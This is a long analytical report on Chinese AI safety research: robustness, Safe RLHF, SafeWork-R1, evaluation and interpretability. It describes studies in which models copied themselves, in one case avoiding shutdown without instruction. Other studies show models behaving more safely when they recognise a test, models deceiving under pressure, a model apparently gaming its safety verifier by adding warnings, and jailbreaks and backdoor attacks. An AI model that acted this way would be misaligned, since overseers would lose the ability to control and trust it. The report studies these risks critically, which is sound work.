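| Distance network, improved training | 54.3% | 41.8% | 40.1% |

The last two columns give lower and upper bounds on the network's accuracy under the worst possible attack within the limit. The lower bound is the certified accuracy, which no such attack can reduce further, and the upper bound is the accuracy measured under the standard attack. For the improved network, the bounds are less than two points apart, so its worst-case accuracy is known almost exactly.

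Making the network robust lowers its accuracy. The improved network classifies just over half of the unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, while ordinary classifiers get more than 95 per cent right. Part of the loss comes from its simple layers, which aren't designed for images, and Zhang and colleagues called for better designs. Results also vary by task. On handwritten digits, with a much larger limit of 0.3, the improved network classified 98.6 per cent correctly and certified 93.2 per cent. On small photographs in 200 classes, a version of the first network certified only 16.3 per cent, even with a limit of 1/255.

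The guarantee takes little computing time. One pass through the training data took about 20 seconds, compared with 112 seconds for a leading earlier method. The distance networks did worse when the limit was very small. At a limit of 2/255, the improved version certified 54.1 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, while a rival method certified 60.5 per cent but needed days of computation to check the images.

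The Peking group later generalised the design into SortNet and proved limits on what more standard 1-Lipschitz networks can represent. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) reports better certified robustness than earlier 1-Lipschitz networks on several datasets.

Researchers in the United States have since made certified networks much larger. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained one with two billion parameters on ImageNet. It classified 57.0 per cent of images correctly and certified 41.2 per cent. These figures aren't comparable with Peking's, which limit the largest change at any point. *LipNeXt* instead limits the total change across an image (the square root of the sum of squared changes) to 36/255. If an attacker spread that change evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each colour value could change by less than a tenth of one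 brightness step.

### Multimodal models and agents

By 2024 Chinese robustness research covered much more than image classifiers. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI judged that this research "remains strong" and cited studies of newer systems. Tsinghua's group and the company RealAI tested how altered images affected Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V, which accept both images and text. Peking University and WeChat researchers tried to plant backdoors in agents that shop online or use software tools, and often succeeded. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in ordinary language also refuse them when they are written as computer code.

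Some of this research shows that new abilities can weaken a model's safeguards. In 2025 researchers in China and Singapore compared five open multimodal models trained to reason step by step with the models they were built from. Jailbreaks were 37.44 per cent more likely to succeed against the reasoning versions, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. The increase was far larger for questions about illegal activity. In about 16 per cent of cases where the reasoning was unsafe, the final answer was still safe, so checking the reasoning alone would overstate the harm.

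### Robots

Robots add a physical risk because a misread image or instruction can cause a wrong movement. Many robots now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A small error early in a task can put the arm out of position and make every later step harder.

In *STRONG-VLA*, a project from Zhejiang, Westlake and Xidian universities, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained such models in two stages. In the first, they disturbed the instructions and then the images, making the disturbances more severe as training went on. In the second, they trained the model on clean data to recover its precision. Unlike classic adversarial training, the method draws disturbances at random instead of searching for the most harmful one, so it improves average performance and gives no protection against a determined attacker.

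The researchers tested 28 kinds of disturbance, including garbled words, misleading additions to the instruction, camera noise and blocked views. The table shows how often OpenVLA, an open robot model, completed simulated tasks. "Mixed training" means training on clean and disturbed data together.

| Disturbance | Original model | Mixed training | STRONG-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, kinds used in training | 47.1% | 65.6% | 68.1% |
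| Text, new kinds | 44.9% | 52.7% | 55.8% |
| Images, kinds used in training | 47.0% | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Images, new kinds | 68.6% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

The method helped a lot with disturbed text but hardly at all with new kinds of image disturbance. Most of the improvement on text came from training on disturbed data in any form, and the method's two stages added only about three points over mixed training. Success on undisturbed tasks fell by one point. The largest gain was on a variant called OpenVLA-OFT, whose success rate when misleading text preceded the instruction rose from 1.5 to 86.3 per cent.

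Robustness to one strength of noise didn't carry over to another. OpenVLA trained with STRONG-VLA completed 65 per cent of tasks under camera noise in the main test, but only 1 per cent in a separate comparison with harsher noise. RobustVLA, a rival method that uses stronger noise in training, completed 60.9 per cent in that comparison. When the colours changed instead, STRONG-VLA completed 69.3 per cent and RobustVLA 38.1 per cent.

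Xie and colleagues also tested two tasks on a real robot arm, with ten attempts per condition. When they disturbed the instruction, success at putting a carrot in a bowl rose from zero to ten. Success at putting a cube on a plate rose only from one to two under the same condition, and fell from eight to six without any disturbance. Ten attempts are too few to interpret the small differences on the cube task, but the contrast between the two tasks suggests that gains in simulation are a poor guide to performance on a particular task.

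### How far do image results carry over to language models?

The image results depend on a limit on the size of changes, which has no good equivalent for text. Changing pixel values by up to 8/255 leaves a cat looking like a cat, so the right answer stays the same. In text, adding the word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a jailbreak may reword a whole request without changing what it asks for. Developers could limit changes to the numbers that represent each token, but a reworded request would fall outside the limit. Even if attacks on image and language models mainly disrupt complex interactions, as Deng suggests, developers would still have to specify which changes a defence should resist.

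Certified defences are the hardest to transfer to language models. Almost all language models rely on attention, which Hu and colleagues left out of their network because there is no straightforward way to limit how fast attention's output changes as its input changes. Their results show that certified image classifiers can grow to billions of parameters, but this is only weak evidence that a chatbot could have a similar guarantee. Even with one, an answer that stays the same under small changes to the input could still be harmful, and detecting a model that deceives its supervisors takes different tests.

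Adversarial training is easier to adapt. Developers can search for prompts that get past a model's safeguards, then train the model to refuse them. The robot results suggest this training will work best against prompts similar to those used in it. Findings about altered images apply more directly to multimodal models, since an attacker can make tiny changes to an image even when the rest of the prompt is text.

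The contest's lesson about averages also applies to language models. A chatbot might resist 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts in a large test but fail nearly every time against one method. Once someone publishes that method, anyone can use it, so developers need to report the worst result as well as the average.

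## How do Chinese groups align models and test the result?

Safety training often conflicts with usefulness, because a chatbot that refuses every request does no harm but helps nobody. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University, gives the example of someone who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer follows the instruction better, but a refusal is safer. In ordinary RLHF, raters give one overall preference, so each rater decides for themselves how much safety should count. Yang's group instead asks raters to judge helpfulness and harm separately.

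### Safe RLHF

The group's 70 annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, financial crime and self-harm. The annotators then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

The researchers used these labels to train two networks. The reward model gives each answer a helpfulness score R, and the cost model gives it a harm score C. Both learn from the rankings with the same kind of formula. For the reward model, the probability that people find answer A more helpful than answer B is

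1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))),

so an answer with a reward of 2 should beat one with a reward of 1 about 73 per cent of the time. The cost model also learns from the safe and unsafe labels, which push the cost of unsafe answers above zero and that of safe answers below it. Rankings alone would show which of two answers is worse but not whether either is acceptable.

The language model then learns to

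maximise the average of R, while keeping the average of C at or below −d,

where a larger d means a stricter limit. In practice, training maximises R − λC, and the multiplier λ changes as training goes on:

ln λ_new = ln λ + αλ(average C + d).

In the last round, λ started at 1, α was 0.04 and the limit was −3. If the average cost is −1, it is 2 above the limit, so λ rises to e^0.08, or about 1.08, and harm counts for more in the next update. If the average cost is −5, λ falls to about 0.92, and the next update gives more weight to helpfulness.

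Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to meet the limit, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they applied the limit to the average cost instead. This is a serious compromise. If 90 answers have a cost of −5 and ten have a cost of +10, the average is −3.5, so the model meets the limit although a tenth of its answers are harmful.

### How well did it work?

The team applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model built on Meta's first Llama. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest version with prompts and added the successful ones to the training data. On the team's test prompts, annotators judged 53.08 per cent of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of the final model's.

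The final model was also more helpful. Human raters compared the models in pairs, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The final model gained 364 points for helpfulness, equivalent to winning about 89 per cent of comparisons with the original, and 238 points for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 80 per cent.

Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed values of the multiplier, from 0.01 to 100. Extreme values improved either helpfulness or safety but worsened the other. GPT-4, which judged this comparison, rated values of 1 and 2 higher, but still below the adjustable multiplier. Asking annotators about helpfulness and safety separately also made them slightly more consistent. They agreed 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

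The fall to 2.45 per cent is good evidence that the method corrects kinds of harmful answers the team already knew about. It is weaker evidence about new attacks, because some test prompts came from the same rounds of attacks as the training prompts. The method also covered only single questions and answers, not attacks that build up to a harmful request over several turns.

The group built the method on *BeaverTails* (2023), its earlier dataset of safety labels. It then released a larger collection of labels in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that accept images. Other researchers have tried to address the method's reliance on an average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one successor that replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee and another that constrains the whole distribution of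 costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. All of these methods still depend on the cost model to detect harm.

### Why safety training wears off

Yang's group has also studied how long the effects of such training last. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pre-training, the long first stage in which they learn to continue ordinary text.

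They treat a language model as a program that compresses text. If the model gives the next token a probability p, a good code needs −log₂ p bits to store it, so a token with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit and one with a probability of 0.25 takes two. Training a model to predict its data is therefore the same as training it to compress the data. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most bits by fitting the largest dataset best. If there are 1,000 tokens of pre-training text for every token of safety data, saving 0.01 bits on each pre-training token is worth as much as saving 10 bits on each safety token.

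The theorem covers the effect of adding a small third dataset, such as a few hundred harmful answers. If the pre-training data is k times larger than the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data worsens roughly k times as fast as its fit to the pre-training data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further under the same pull.

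The proof covers a model that compresses all three datasets together, but in practice developers train on them one after another. This matters because networks trained in sequence often forget what they learned earliest, which would favour the safety data over the pre-training text. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which the researchers call its main theoretical limitation. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the experiments.

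In one set of experiments, the team saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and collected each version's answers. It then trained earlier versions on later answers, and later versions on earlier answers. The second kind of training gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets. The gap was sometimes large (0.227 against 0.323) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). These losses also depend on how predictable each set of answers is, so they are an imperfect measure of how easily a model changes.

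The other experiments are more convincing. The team trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe than models trained on fewer. Their lower final safety is hard to explain without something like the proposed rebound, though a faster decline from a higher starting point would be unsurprising. The initial decline was steeper in larger models (three sizes were tested, up to 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pre-training.

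If this pattern holds for much larger models, adding more safety examples at the end of training won't keep open-weight models safe, because anyone can train them further on a small set of harmful examples. Ji and colleagues suggest removing harmful text before pre-training, though they note that this is expensive. Freezing the refusal circuit, as SafeSeek does, wouldn't prevent this kind of attack, because an attacker with the weights can unfreeze it.

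### The 45-degree principle

Shanghai AI Laboratory's approach starts from the balance between safety and capability throughout AI development. In the position paper *Towards AI-45° Law*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024), with Zhou Bowen as senior author, argue that safety and capability should rise at the same rate, following the 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability. They say that current systems are far below this line because developers add safety measures only after they have built a model and found its faults.

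The paper sets two thresholds for how far below the line a system may fall. Developers should test a system more strictly once it crosses the "yellow line". The "red line" marks dangers that could be catastrophic and irreversible. The paper takes five examples of these from an international series of scientific meetings: self-replication or self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception.

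Despite its name, the 45-degree law is a recommendation, and whether a model meets it depends on how safety is measured. A model that scores 80 for capability and 60 for safety is below the line. If testers switch to an easier safety test on which it scores 80, it moves onto the line without becoming any safer. The law is still useful for allocating resources, since following it means increasing safety work whenever models improve. Too much caution also departs from the law, and Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *R²AI* that staying above the line could hold back innovation unnecessarily.

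R²AI ("resistant and resilient AI") is the laboratory's proposal for keeping to the line. It is meant to resist known threats and recover from unforeseen ones. A fast safety model would respond to users in real time, while a slower one would reason through difficult cases and verify the results. Both would learn from simulated attacks in a "safety wind tunnel". Over time, the fast model would learn what the slow one had worked out, much as an immune system responds more quickly to a repeat infection.

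The argument for long-term safety works by induction. Developers start with a system that is verifiably within a safety margin and make sure each upgrade stays within it. If a system leaves the margin, they halt it, redefine the margin and rebuild from components they trust.

Sun and colleagues offer no experiments, and the induction holds only if every step does. Nobody can yet verify that a large language model is within a broad safety margin. Even the certified image classifiers from Peking University are guaranteed only to give the same answer when an image changes slightly. Small chances of failure also add up over many upgrades. If each upgrade has a 99 per cent chance of staying within the margin, the chance that 100 in a row do so is about 37 per cent. The plan to halt and rebuild addresses this problem only if someone notices the failure in time.

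### SafeWork-R1

Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes an attempt to improve a model's safety and general ability at the same time. The team started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which accepts text and images, and first trained it to reason at length before answering. They then used reinforcement learning to reward safety, good values, correct knowledge and general ability together. Later stages discouraged unnecessarily long reasoning and taught the model to search for information and state how confident it was.

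People couldn't judge so many answers, so the team trained separate models, called verifiers, to score them. They trained the safety verifier on existing datasets and about 45,000 hand-labelled examples with images, and the value verifier on about 80,000 examples. The table compares the finished model with the one it started from. One of the tests comes from *Flames* (2023), whose adversarial questions are in Chinese.

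| Test | Original model | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of four safety tests | 63.4% | 89.2% |
| Harmless answers on Flames | 39.1% | 65.3% |
| Harmless answers to jailbreaks over several turns | 60.6% | 90.2% |
| Average of five reasoning tests | 61.2% | 68.9% |
| Responses to moral situations shown in images | 75.7% | 70.9% |
| Following exact instructions | 86.3% | 74.9% |

Safety and reasoning both improved a lot. The model answered 99.2 per cent of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 91.2 per cent, so the safety gain didn't come from refusing more often. However, its ability to follow exact instructions, such as a word limit, fell by more than 11 points. The paper describes this as no significant drop, which is hard to accept for a model intended for general use.

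The reasoning scores may have improved because the team also taught the original model to reason at length, so they don't show that safety training helps a model reason. A version based on a DeepSeek model that already reasoned is a better test. Its scores fell by about one point on two science and mathematics tests and rose by seven to nine points on three others. Safety and capability can therefore improve together when developers train for both. Measuring the effect of safety training on capability would require a third model with the same capability training but no safety training.

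The jailbreak results need more caution because the safety verifier that judged the answers had also rewarded the model during training. The model may have learned to get good scores from the verifier, for example by adding warnings. Shanghai AI Lab staff read some of the conversations and found signs of this. The model included more warnings than other models did, and the verifier gave low harm scores to some answers that contained harmful content.

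One of the clearest gains, a drop in confident errors, doesn't depend on the verifier. On questions that require searching for information, the original model gave confident but wrong answers 43 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for SafeWork-R1. A model whose answers express uncertainty is easier to supervise, whatever values its developers chose.

### Can models copy themselves?

Self-replication is one of the 45-degree paper's red lines. In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two open-weight models had already crossed it. They connected each model to a program that let it type commands, read the results and plan three steps ahead. Each model started in a folder containing its own weights and the program's code. The researchers told it to "replicate yourself as a running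 instance on the local device" and then did not intervene. A trial succeeded if a separate working copy was running at the end.

Qwen2.5-72B replicated itself in nine of ten trials and Llama3.1-70B in five. With only ten trials, Llama's true success rate could plausibly be from about 20 to 80 per cent. Neither model refused, which suggests that their developers hadn't trained them to treat self-replication as harmful.

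Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models in a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. This time, each model had to copy itself to a second virtual computer, and 11 succeeded at least once in ten trials. One model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three trials. Models that scored higher on a general ability test tended to do better (correlation 0.69). The tested models are weak by late 2026 standards, so there is little reason to doubt that current ones could do the same when told to.

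These results depended on the setup and the instruction. In both studies, researchers told the models to replicate. In the follow-up, the prompt also included login details for the second computer, which the researchers had equipped with a suitable processor, and the model's folder contained scripts for starting a copy. The models still had to work out the order of the steps, fix errors and install missing software. A model escaping from a company's servers would also have to reach its own protected weights, find and pay for hardware, and avoid detection.

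OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their models could do little of what self-replication requires. Pan and colleagues suggest that the companies' tests did not bring out the models' full abilities. But the tasks also differed. OpenAI's included a Bitcoin wallet and DeepMind's a commercial cloud service, while the models in the Fudan test requested a computer from a simplified local service. A model could therefore pass the Fudan test and fail the companies' tests without either result being wrong.

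In the 2024 study's experiment on avoiding shutdown, the researchers added code that caught the shutdown signal and told the model to replicate before it was shut down. Because the model was following an instruction, the result doesn't show whether it would try to survive without one. The follow-up reports a more worrying case, in which a system working on an unrelated task found signs that people intended to shut it down and copied itself without being told to. The scenario was designed to produce such behaviour, so the result shows that the behaviour is possible but not how common it would be in ordinary use.

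### Do models behave better when they recognise a test?

All of these tests rely on a model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. *Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), another Fudan study, examined whether models give safer answers when they recognise a test. Its definition of evaluation faking doesn't require an intention to deceive, since a model might have learned the behaviour from text about people who behave better when observed.

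The main experiment used 313 forbidden requests, each combined with a role-play jailbreak. The researchers gave 17 models these requests in eight settings with different clues. They used another language model to check whether each tested model's written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation. Its labels matched human labels 95 per cent of the time.

The table gives results for five of the models. The first number in each cell is the percentage of safe answers, and the number in brackets is how often the model mentioned a test.

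| Model | No clues | Told about the test | Prompted to consider whether it is a test | Same prompt, with memory of recent tests | Same memory, told it is not a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 (9) | 100 (59) | 87 (18) | 99 (38) | 96 (5) |
| Mistral-Large | 3 (0) | 78 (74) | 6 (13) | 92 (97) | 72 (6) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55 (3) | 100 (94) | 62 (14) | 93 (55) | 74 (11) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 (6) | 34 (80) | 2 (55) | 7 (92) | 2 (7) |
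| Llama3.3-70B | 5 (0) | 10 (1) | 5 (0) | 23 (0) | 11 (0) |

Clues changed how some models behaved. Mistral-Large gave safe answers 3 per cent of the time without clues, but 78 per cent of the time when the prompt described the test. The description covered the test's subject, scoring and possible consequences, which is close to describing a good answer.

Models rarely noticed the test without help. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, mentioned it in 12 per cent of cases, and none of the other 16 models did so in more than 9 per cent. Though small, these unaided rates are the most important finding for ordinary safety tests.

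The results also support the proposed explanation less well than the paper suggests. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned a test in 92 per cent of cases when it had a memory of earlier ones, yet only 7 per cent of its answers were safe. With the same memory, Llama3.3-70B's share of safe answers rose from 5 to 23 per cent, though it never mentioned a test. When told there was no test, Mistral-Large mentioned one in only 6 per cent of cases but still answered safely 72 per cent of the time. Fan and colleagues interpret this last result as resistance to misleading instructions.

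A simpler explanation is that the contents of the memory made the models cautious. It held the five most recent test records, so it contained a series of harmful requests and possibly the models' own earlier refusals. The control condition used ordinary conversations, which were neither tests nor harmful. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by giving models a memory of harmful requests from ordinary users, or of a harmless test such as a mathematics exam.

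The paper also reports that larger models and reasoning models react more strongly to clues. The effect grows fairly consistently with size, although individual models vary a lot. The evidence on reasoning comes from three pairs of models, but in the DeepSeek pair the clues increased recognition more in the model without reasoning training. Testers should remove obvious signs of a test from their prompts, but the study cannot show how much of a typical safety score comes from models recognising that they are being tested.

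### Tests of deception

Two different tests from 2025 are called DeceptionBench, and *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) cites both. Yang Yaodong's group introduced one in May in *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (2025), and Huang, Sun and colleagues introduced the other in October. A DeceptionBench score is therefore meaningful only if its source specifies which test produced it.

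The Peking University version has 180 scenarios, which the researchers wrote by hand. They cover five kinds of behaviour:

- telling users what they want to hear
- breaking rules or manipulating information to reach a goal
- avoiding an honest answer under pressure
- behaving well only under monitoring
- deliberately doing badly at a task

Each scenario gives the model an outside goal that conflicts with what it would otherwise do, and the test checks whether its responses with and without that goal are inconsistent. For example, a model might criticise a business plan when asked for its honest view, but praise the same plan when the user hopes for good news.

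This design assumes that the model has a stable opinion. If its opinion changes with the wording, the two answers may be inconsistent without any deception. The outside goals are also meant to encourage deception, so the results measure how readily the model deceives under pressure, not how often it deceives ordinary users.

*SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that help write software, better isolates the effect of pressure. Its 720 cases in Chinese and English include neutral versions and versions with a reward or added pressure. The seven models tested deceived substantially even in the neutral versions, so pressure can't explain all of the behaviour. However, some cases ask the model to fabricate or hide information for the user. A model that complies is helping the user deceive others, which developers can address by training it to refuse. Deceiving the user by presenting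 an unworkable project as achievable is a different problem.

### Whose values are the target?

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University created the Flames benchmark because models scored well on existing safety tests without being reliably harmless. It covers common concerns such as safety and fairness, and adds a moral dimension that includes Chinese values such as harmony. Every model in the original study did fairly badly, especially on safety and fairness.

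Later results suggest that a low score on Flames is weak evidence of whether a model has Chinese values. In the SafeWork-R1 tests, 39.1 per cent of the original Qwen model's answers were completely harmless, compared with 38.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 36.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. If familiarity with Chinese values decided the result, a leading Chinese model should have been well ahead. The difficulty of the questions and the strict scoring probably matter more. SafeWork-R1's values have mixed origins. Chinese experts in the humanities and social sciences helped to draw up the list of topics, but GPT-4o wrote the scenarios used to train SafeWork-R1's value verifier.

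Safety training and China's content rules overlap most directly on political content. Safe RLHF includes "Controversial Topics, Politics" among its 14 harm categories, alongside categories such as child abuse and terrorism. A cost model trained on such labels can learn to treat political discussion as a harm. When GPT-4 judged the models' harmlessness, it was instructed to consider whether they avoided political controversy or handled it neutrally. Neither the category nor the instruction mentions the Communist Party, and Western companies also train chatbots to be careful about politics.

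The method would work the same way if a government decided which political answers were unsafe. Annotators would label those answers as harmful, training would penalize them, and the model would learn to avoid them. This training would also help the model pass the political part of FlagEval. Researchers who reject the labels can still use the algorithm, because they can replace the labels without changing the rest.

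A single safety score hides these choices. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts that a model should refuse, of which 200 are political and 800 ask for help with things like weapons or fraud. A model that refuses all the political prompts and 680 of the others scores 88 per cent overall, but only 85 per cent on the non-political prompts. The same problem can arise during training with Safe RLHF, which limits average cost, so very cautious political answers can offset dangerous answers on other subjects. Separate limits and scores for each category would prevent this, and readers who disagree about politics could still compare how well models refuse to help with weapons.

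## How does Chinese interpretability differ from Western mechanistic interpretability?

Concern about what a model might be hiding shaped Western interpretability from early on, whereas most Chinese interpretability research started from other questions. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, for example, can pass any test based only on its answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one of four reasons to examine a model's internals as well as its behaviour.

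### How the Western programme arose

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in a series of posts that OpenAI researchers wrote between March 2020 and April 2021. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from increasingly distrusted saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an answer. Some of the team then moved to Anthropic and switched from image networks to language models. They compared their work to recovering a program's readable source code from the file a computer runs.

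Many Western mechanistic interpretability researchers came from outside machine learning and joined the field because they feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publishing at all because the findings might help developers build dangerous systems faster. The MATS training programme brought in newcomers from 2021, and charities linked to effective altruism gave millions of dollars in grants. Wiblin, a podcast host, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

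University researchers had been analysing language models since about 2016, often with the same methods. They held their first large workshop in 2018, and some later complained that the newcomers were rediscovering old results. The Western field therefore has an academic branch that was little influenced by fears of catastrophe, and its researchers are the closest Western counterparts to Chinese professors.

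*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) gives the best statement of the field's aims. Researchers want to monitor models for signs of dangerous reasoning, edit their internal mechanisms, predict how they will act in new situations, improve their training and efficiency, and learn things from them about the world that people don't know. Their method is to break a network into parts, work out what each part does, and test the answer.

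Of the paper's 29 contributors, nine worked at universities, seven at companies, and 13 at non-profits and other independent groups. Six were at Apollo Research, which compiled the paper for the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences. None of the 29 gave a Chinese affiliation, and neither did any of the 27 people who wrote Barez and colleagues' survey, most of whom work at universities. Author lists are better evidence of professional connections than of who does the research, but these two suggest that Chinese groups have had little part in setting the Western agenda.

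Western researchers disagree about how fully they need to understand a model. Some, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, want a complete account of how a model computes its answers, because a partial one could miss a hidden fault. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains why Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up that goal for practical safety tasks that it can test on current models. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which are simple detectors trained on activations. Barez and colleagues say researchers often assume that understanding a model makes it safer but have hardly tested this.

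The term "mechanistic interpretability" also makes comparison difficult because people define it differently. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that some people use it for any research from the community that grew up around Olah's work. Almost no Chinese research could qualify under that definition, whatever its methods. Barez and colleagues use a technical definition, which requires researchers to examine a model's internals and change something to establish causes. The technical definition is fairer for this comparison because Chinese research can meet it.

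### Outputs or internals?

The best-known Chinese theory, Zhang Quanshi's theory of interactions, explains a network's output by which inputs act together, but doesn't explain the steps in between. Concordia AI's 2024 survey found little Chinese interpretability work on frontier models. On their own, these two findings would suggest that Chinese researchers explain outputs while Western researchers explain internals.

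Research at Fudan, Peking, Tsinghua and Zhejiang universities contradicts this. A recent example is *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026), a project led by Zhejiang University with partners in Singapore and elsewhere. It presents a system of AI agents that proposes explanations of a model's behaviour, runs the experiments and checks the results. The system draws on a database of 13,000 studies and a library of 32 methods.

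In one case, the agents examined how a model separates facts from other people's beliefs. The final of the 2026 World Cup was in New Jersey, but suppose a prompt says that James believes it is in Los Angeles. A model should answer "New Jersey" when asked where the final was and "Los Angeles" when asked what James believes. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, switching off one attention head reduced accuracy on the question about James from 86 to 34 per cent, while accuracy on the factual question stayed at 71 per cent. Switching off three other heads reduced accuracy on the factual question from 78 to 21 per cent and raised accuracy on the question about James to 100 per cent.

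The second result suggests that the three heads restore the model's own knowledge when the prompt contradicts it. Without them, the model mostly repeats what James believes. Because this is a causal study of the model's internal parts, it meets the technical definition of mechanistic interpretability.

Western researchers have also worked extensively on explaining outputs. SHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide a prediction among its inputs, came from the University of Washington, and Google researchers developed integrated gradients, another common attribution method. Sharkey and colleagues describe attribution as the main response when networks first became too large to read, before interest grew in the general methods a network learns. Zhang's theory is a more elaborate approach to the earlier problem of explaining why a model gave a particular answer. The contrast between Chinese work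 on outputs and Western work on internals is therefore partly a difference in period, and it has shrunk as Chinese groups have moved to language models.

### Theorems or case studies?

Several prominent Chinese groups often prove theorems. Zhang's group proved a limit on the number of interactions, Xu's proved parts of the frequency principle, and Yang Yaodong's derived a theorem about why safety training wears off. The best-known Western results are mostly case studies. In one, researchers found the pairs of attention heads that complete repeated phrases. In another, researchers found that a small transformer had learned to add numbers as on a clock face by converting them into waves.

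There is also plenty of Western theory, however. Timaeus, a non-profit, and researchers at the University of Melbourne use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, to study how networks change during training. One of their main tools, the local learning coefficient, measures a model's effective complexity. It can distinguish two models that have the same training loss but learned different solutions, so it is closely related to Xu's work on condensation. Western researchers also independently described the frequency principle.

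Much of the newer Chinese work on language models contains no theorems. SafeSeek, Llama Scope and the Tsinghua study of safety neurons all rely on experiments. Nobody seems to have counted theoretical papers on each side, so a few well-known professors may prefer theorems, rather than Chinese researchers in general. Western researchers don't avoid theory on principle, since Sharkey and colleagues list the lack of solid theory behind current methods, including sparse autoencoders, as an open problem.

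### Better models or hidden goals?

The two fields differ most clearly in their purpose. Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden goal and asked several teams, who weren't told the goal, to find it with whatever methods they liked, as practice for detecting a goal that nobody had planted. Anthropic also found a direction in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that researchers could add to see how the model behaved when it was less aware of being tested.

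Chinese studies of model internals end with an improved model more often than Western ones do. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* is organised around this goal, and NSFC's largest 2026 grants for theory require projects to produce a better architecture. Even when Chinese researchers look for something hidden in a model, they tend to know beforehand what it is. SafeSeek can remove a planted backdoor, but only with examples that contain the trigger, whereas the teams in Anthropic's exercise had to discover what was wrong with the model.

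One exception is the Zhejiang system's study of how a harmful trait can pass from one model to another. The system's agents trained a version of Qwen3.5-9B to give unsafe advice about chemistry laboratories, collected its answers, and kept only those that another model judged safe. They then trained a fresh copy of Qwen on these answers. On questions with images, the copy gave unsafe responses 48.6 per cent of the time, compared with 20.3 per cent for the untrained model and 18.3 per cent for a copy trained on an ordinary model's answers.

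This is a good example of a danger that developers can't find by reading the training data. It extends earlier American work on "subliminal learning", in which a model that liked owls passed on the preference through lists of numbers. The comparison with an ordinary teacher rules out the possibility that any further training would have had this effect. But each average comes from only three training runs, and some unsafe answers may have passed the filter. The experiment measured behaviour and didn't identify the internal mechanism.

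At Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhou Bowen and his colleagues include mechanistic interpretability in their long-term plan for safety. Their "causal ladder" has three layers: training a model to be roughly aligned, intervening on it, and having it reflect on its own conduct. Mechanistic interpretability belongs to the middle layer. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three senior researchers, objects that mechanistic interpretability is still a research goal, not a working tool. Still, the plan shows that a leading Chinese laboratory wants interpretability for safety as well as for performance.

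Some Western researchers also want better models. Sharkey and colleagues, for example, list improving training as one of five aims. The difference is in emphasis, and nobody has measured it by counting papers by purpose. Even so, the evidence for it is stronger than for the other proposed differences, because it appears in Chinese grant rules as well as in individual papers.

### Small and open models

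Chinese interpretability researchers mostly study small models with public weights. The studies by OpenMOSS and by Lou and colleagues used models with at most about 14 billion parameters. Anthropic, by contrast, can examine its own latest model.

Companies rarely let outsiders see the activations of their best models, so Western academics are in much the same position as Chinese ones. They have spent years on GPT-2 and on Pythia, a family of small models from the American non-profit EleutherAI. Small models also have scientific advantages. The Zhejiang system used Pythia and OLMo, another American family, because their developers had published weights from throughout training, which showed when the belief heads formed.

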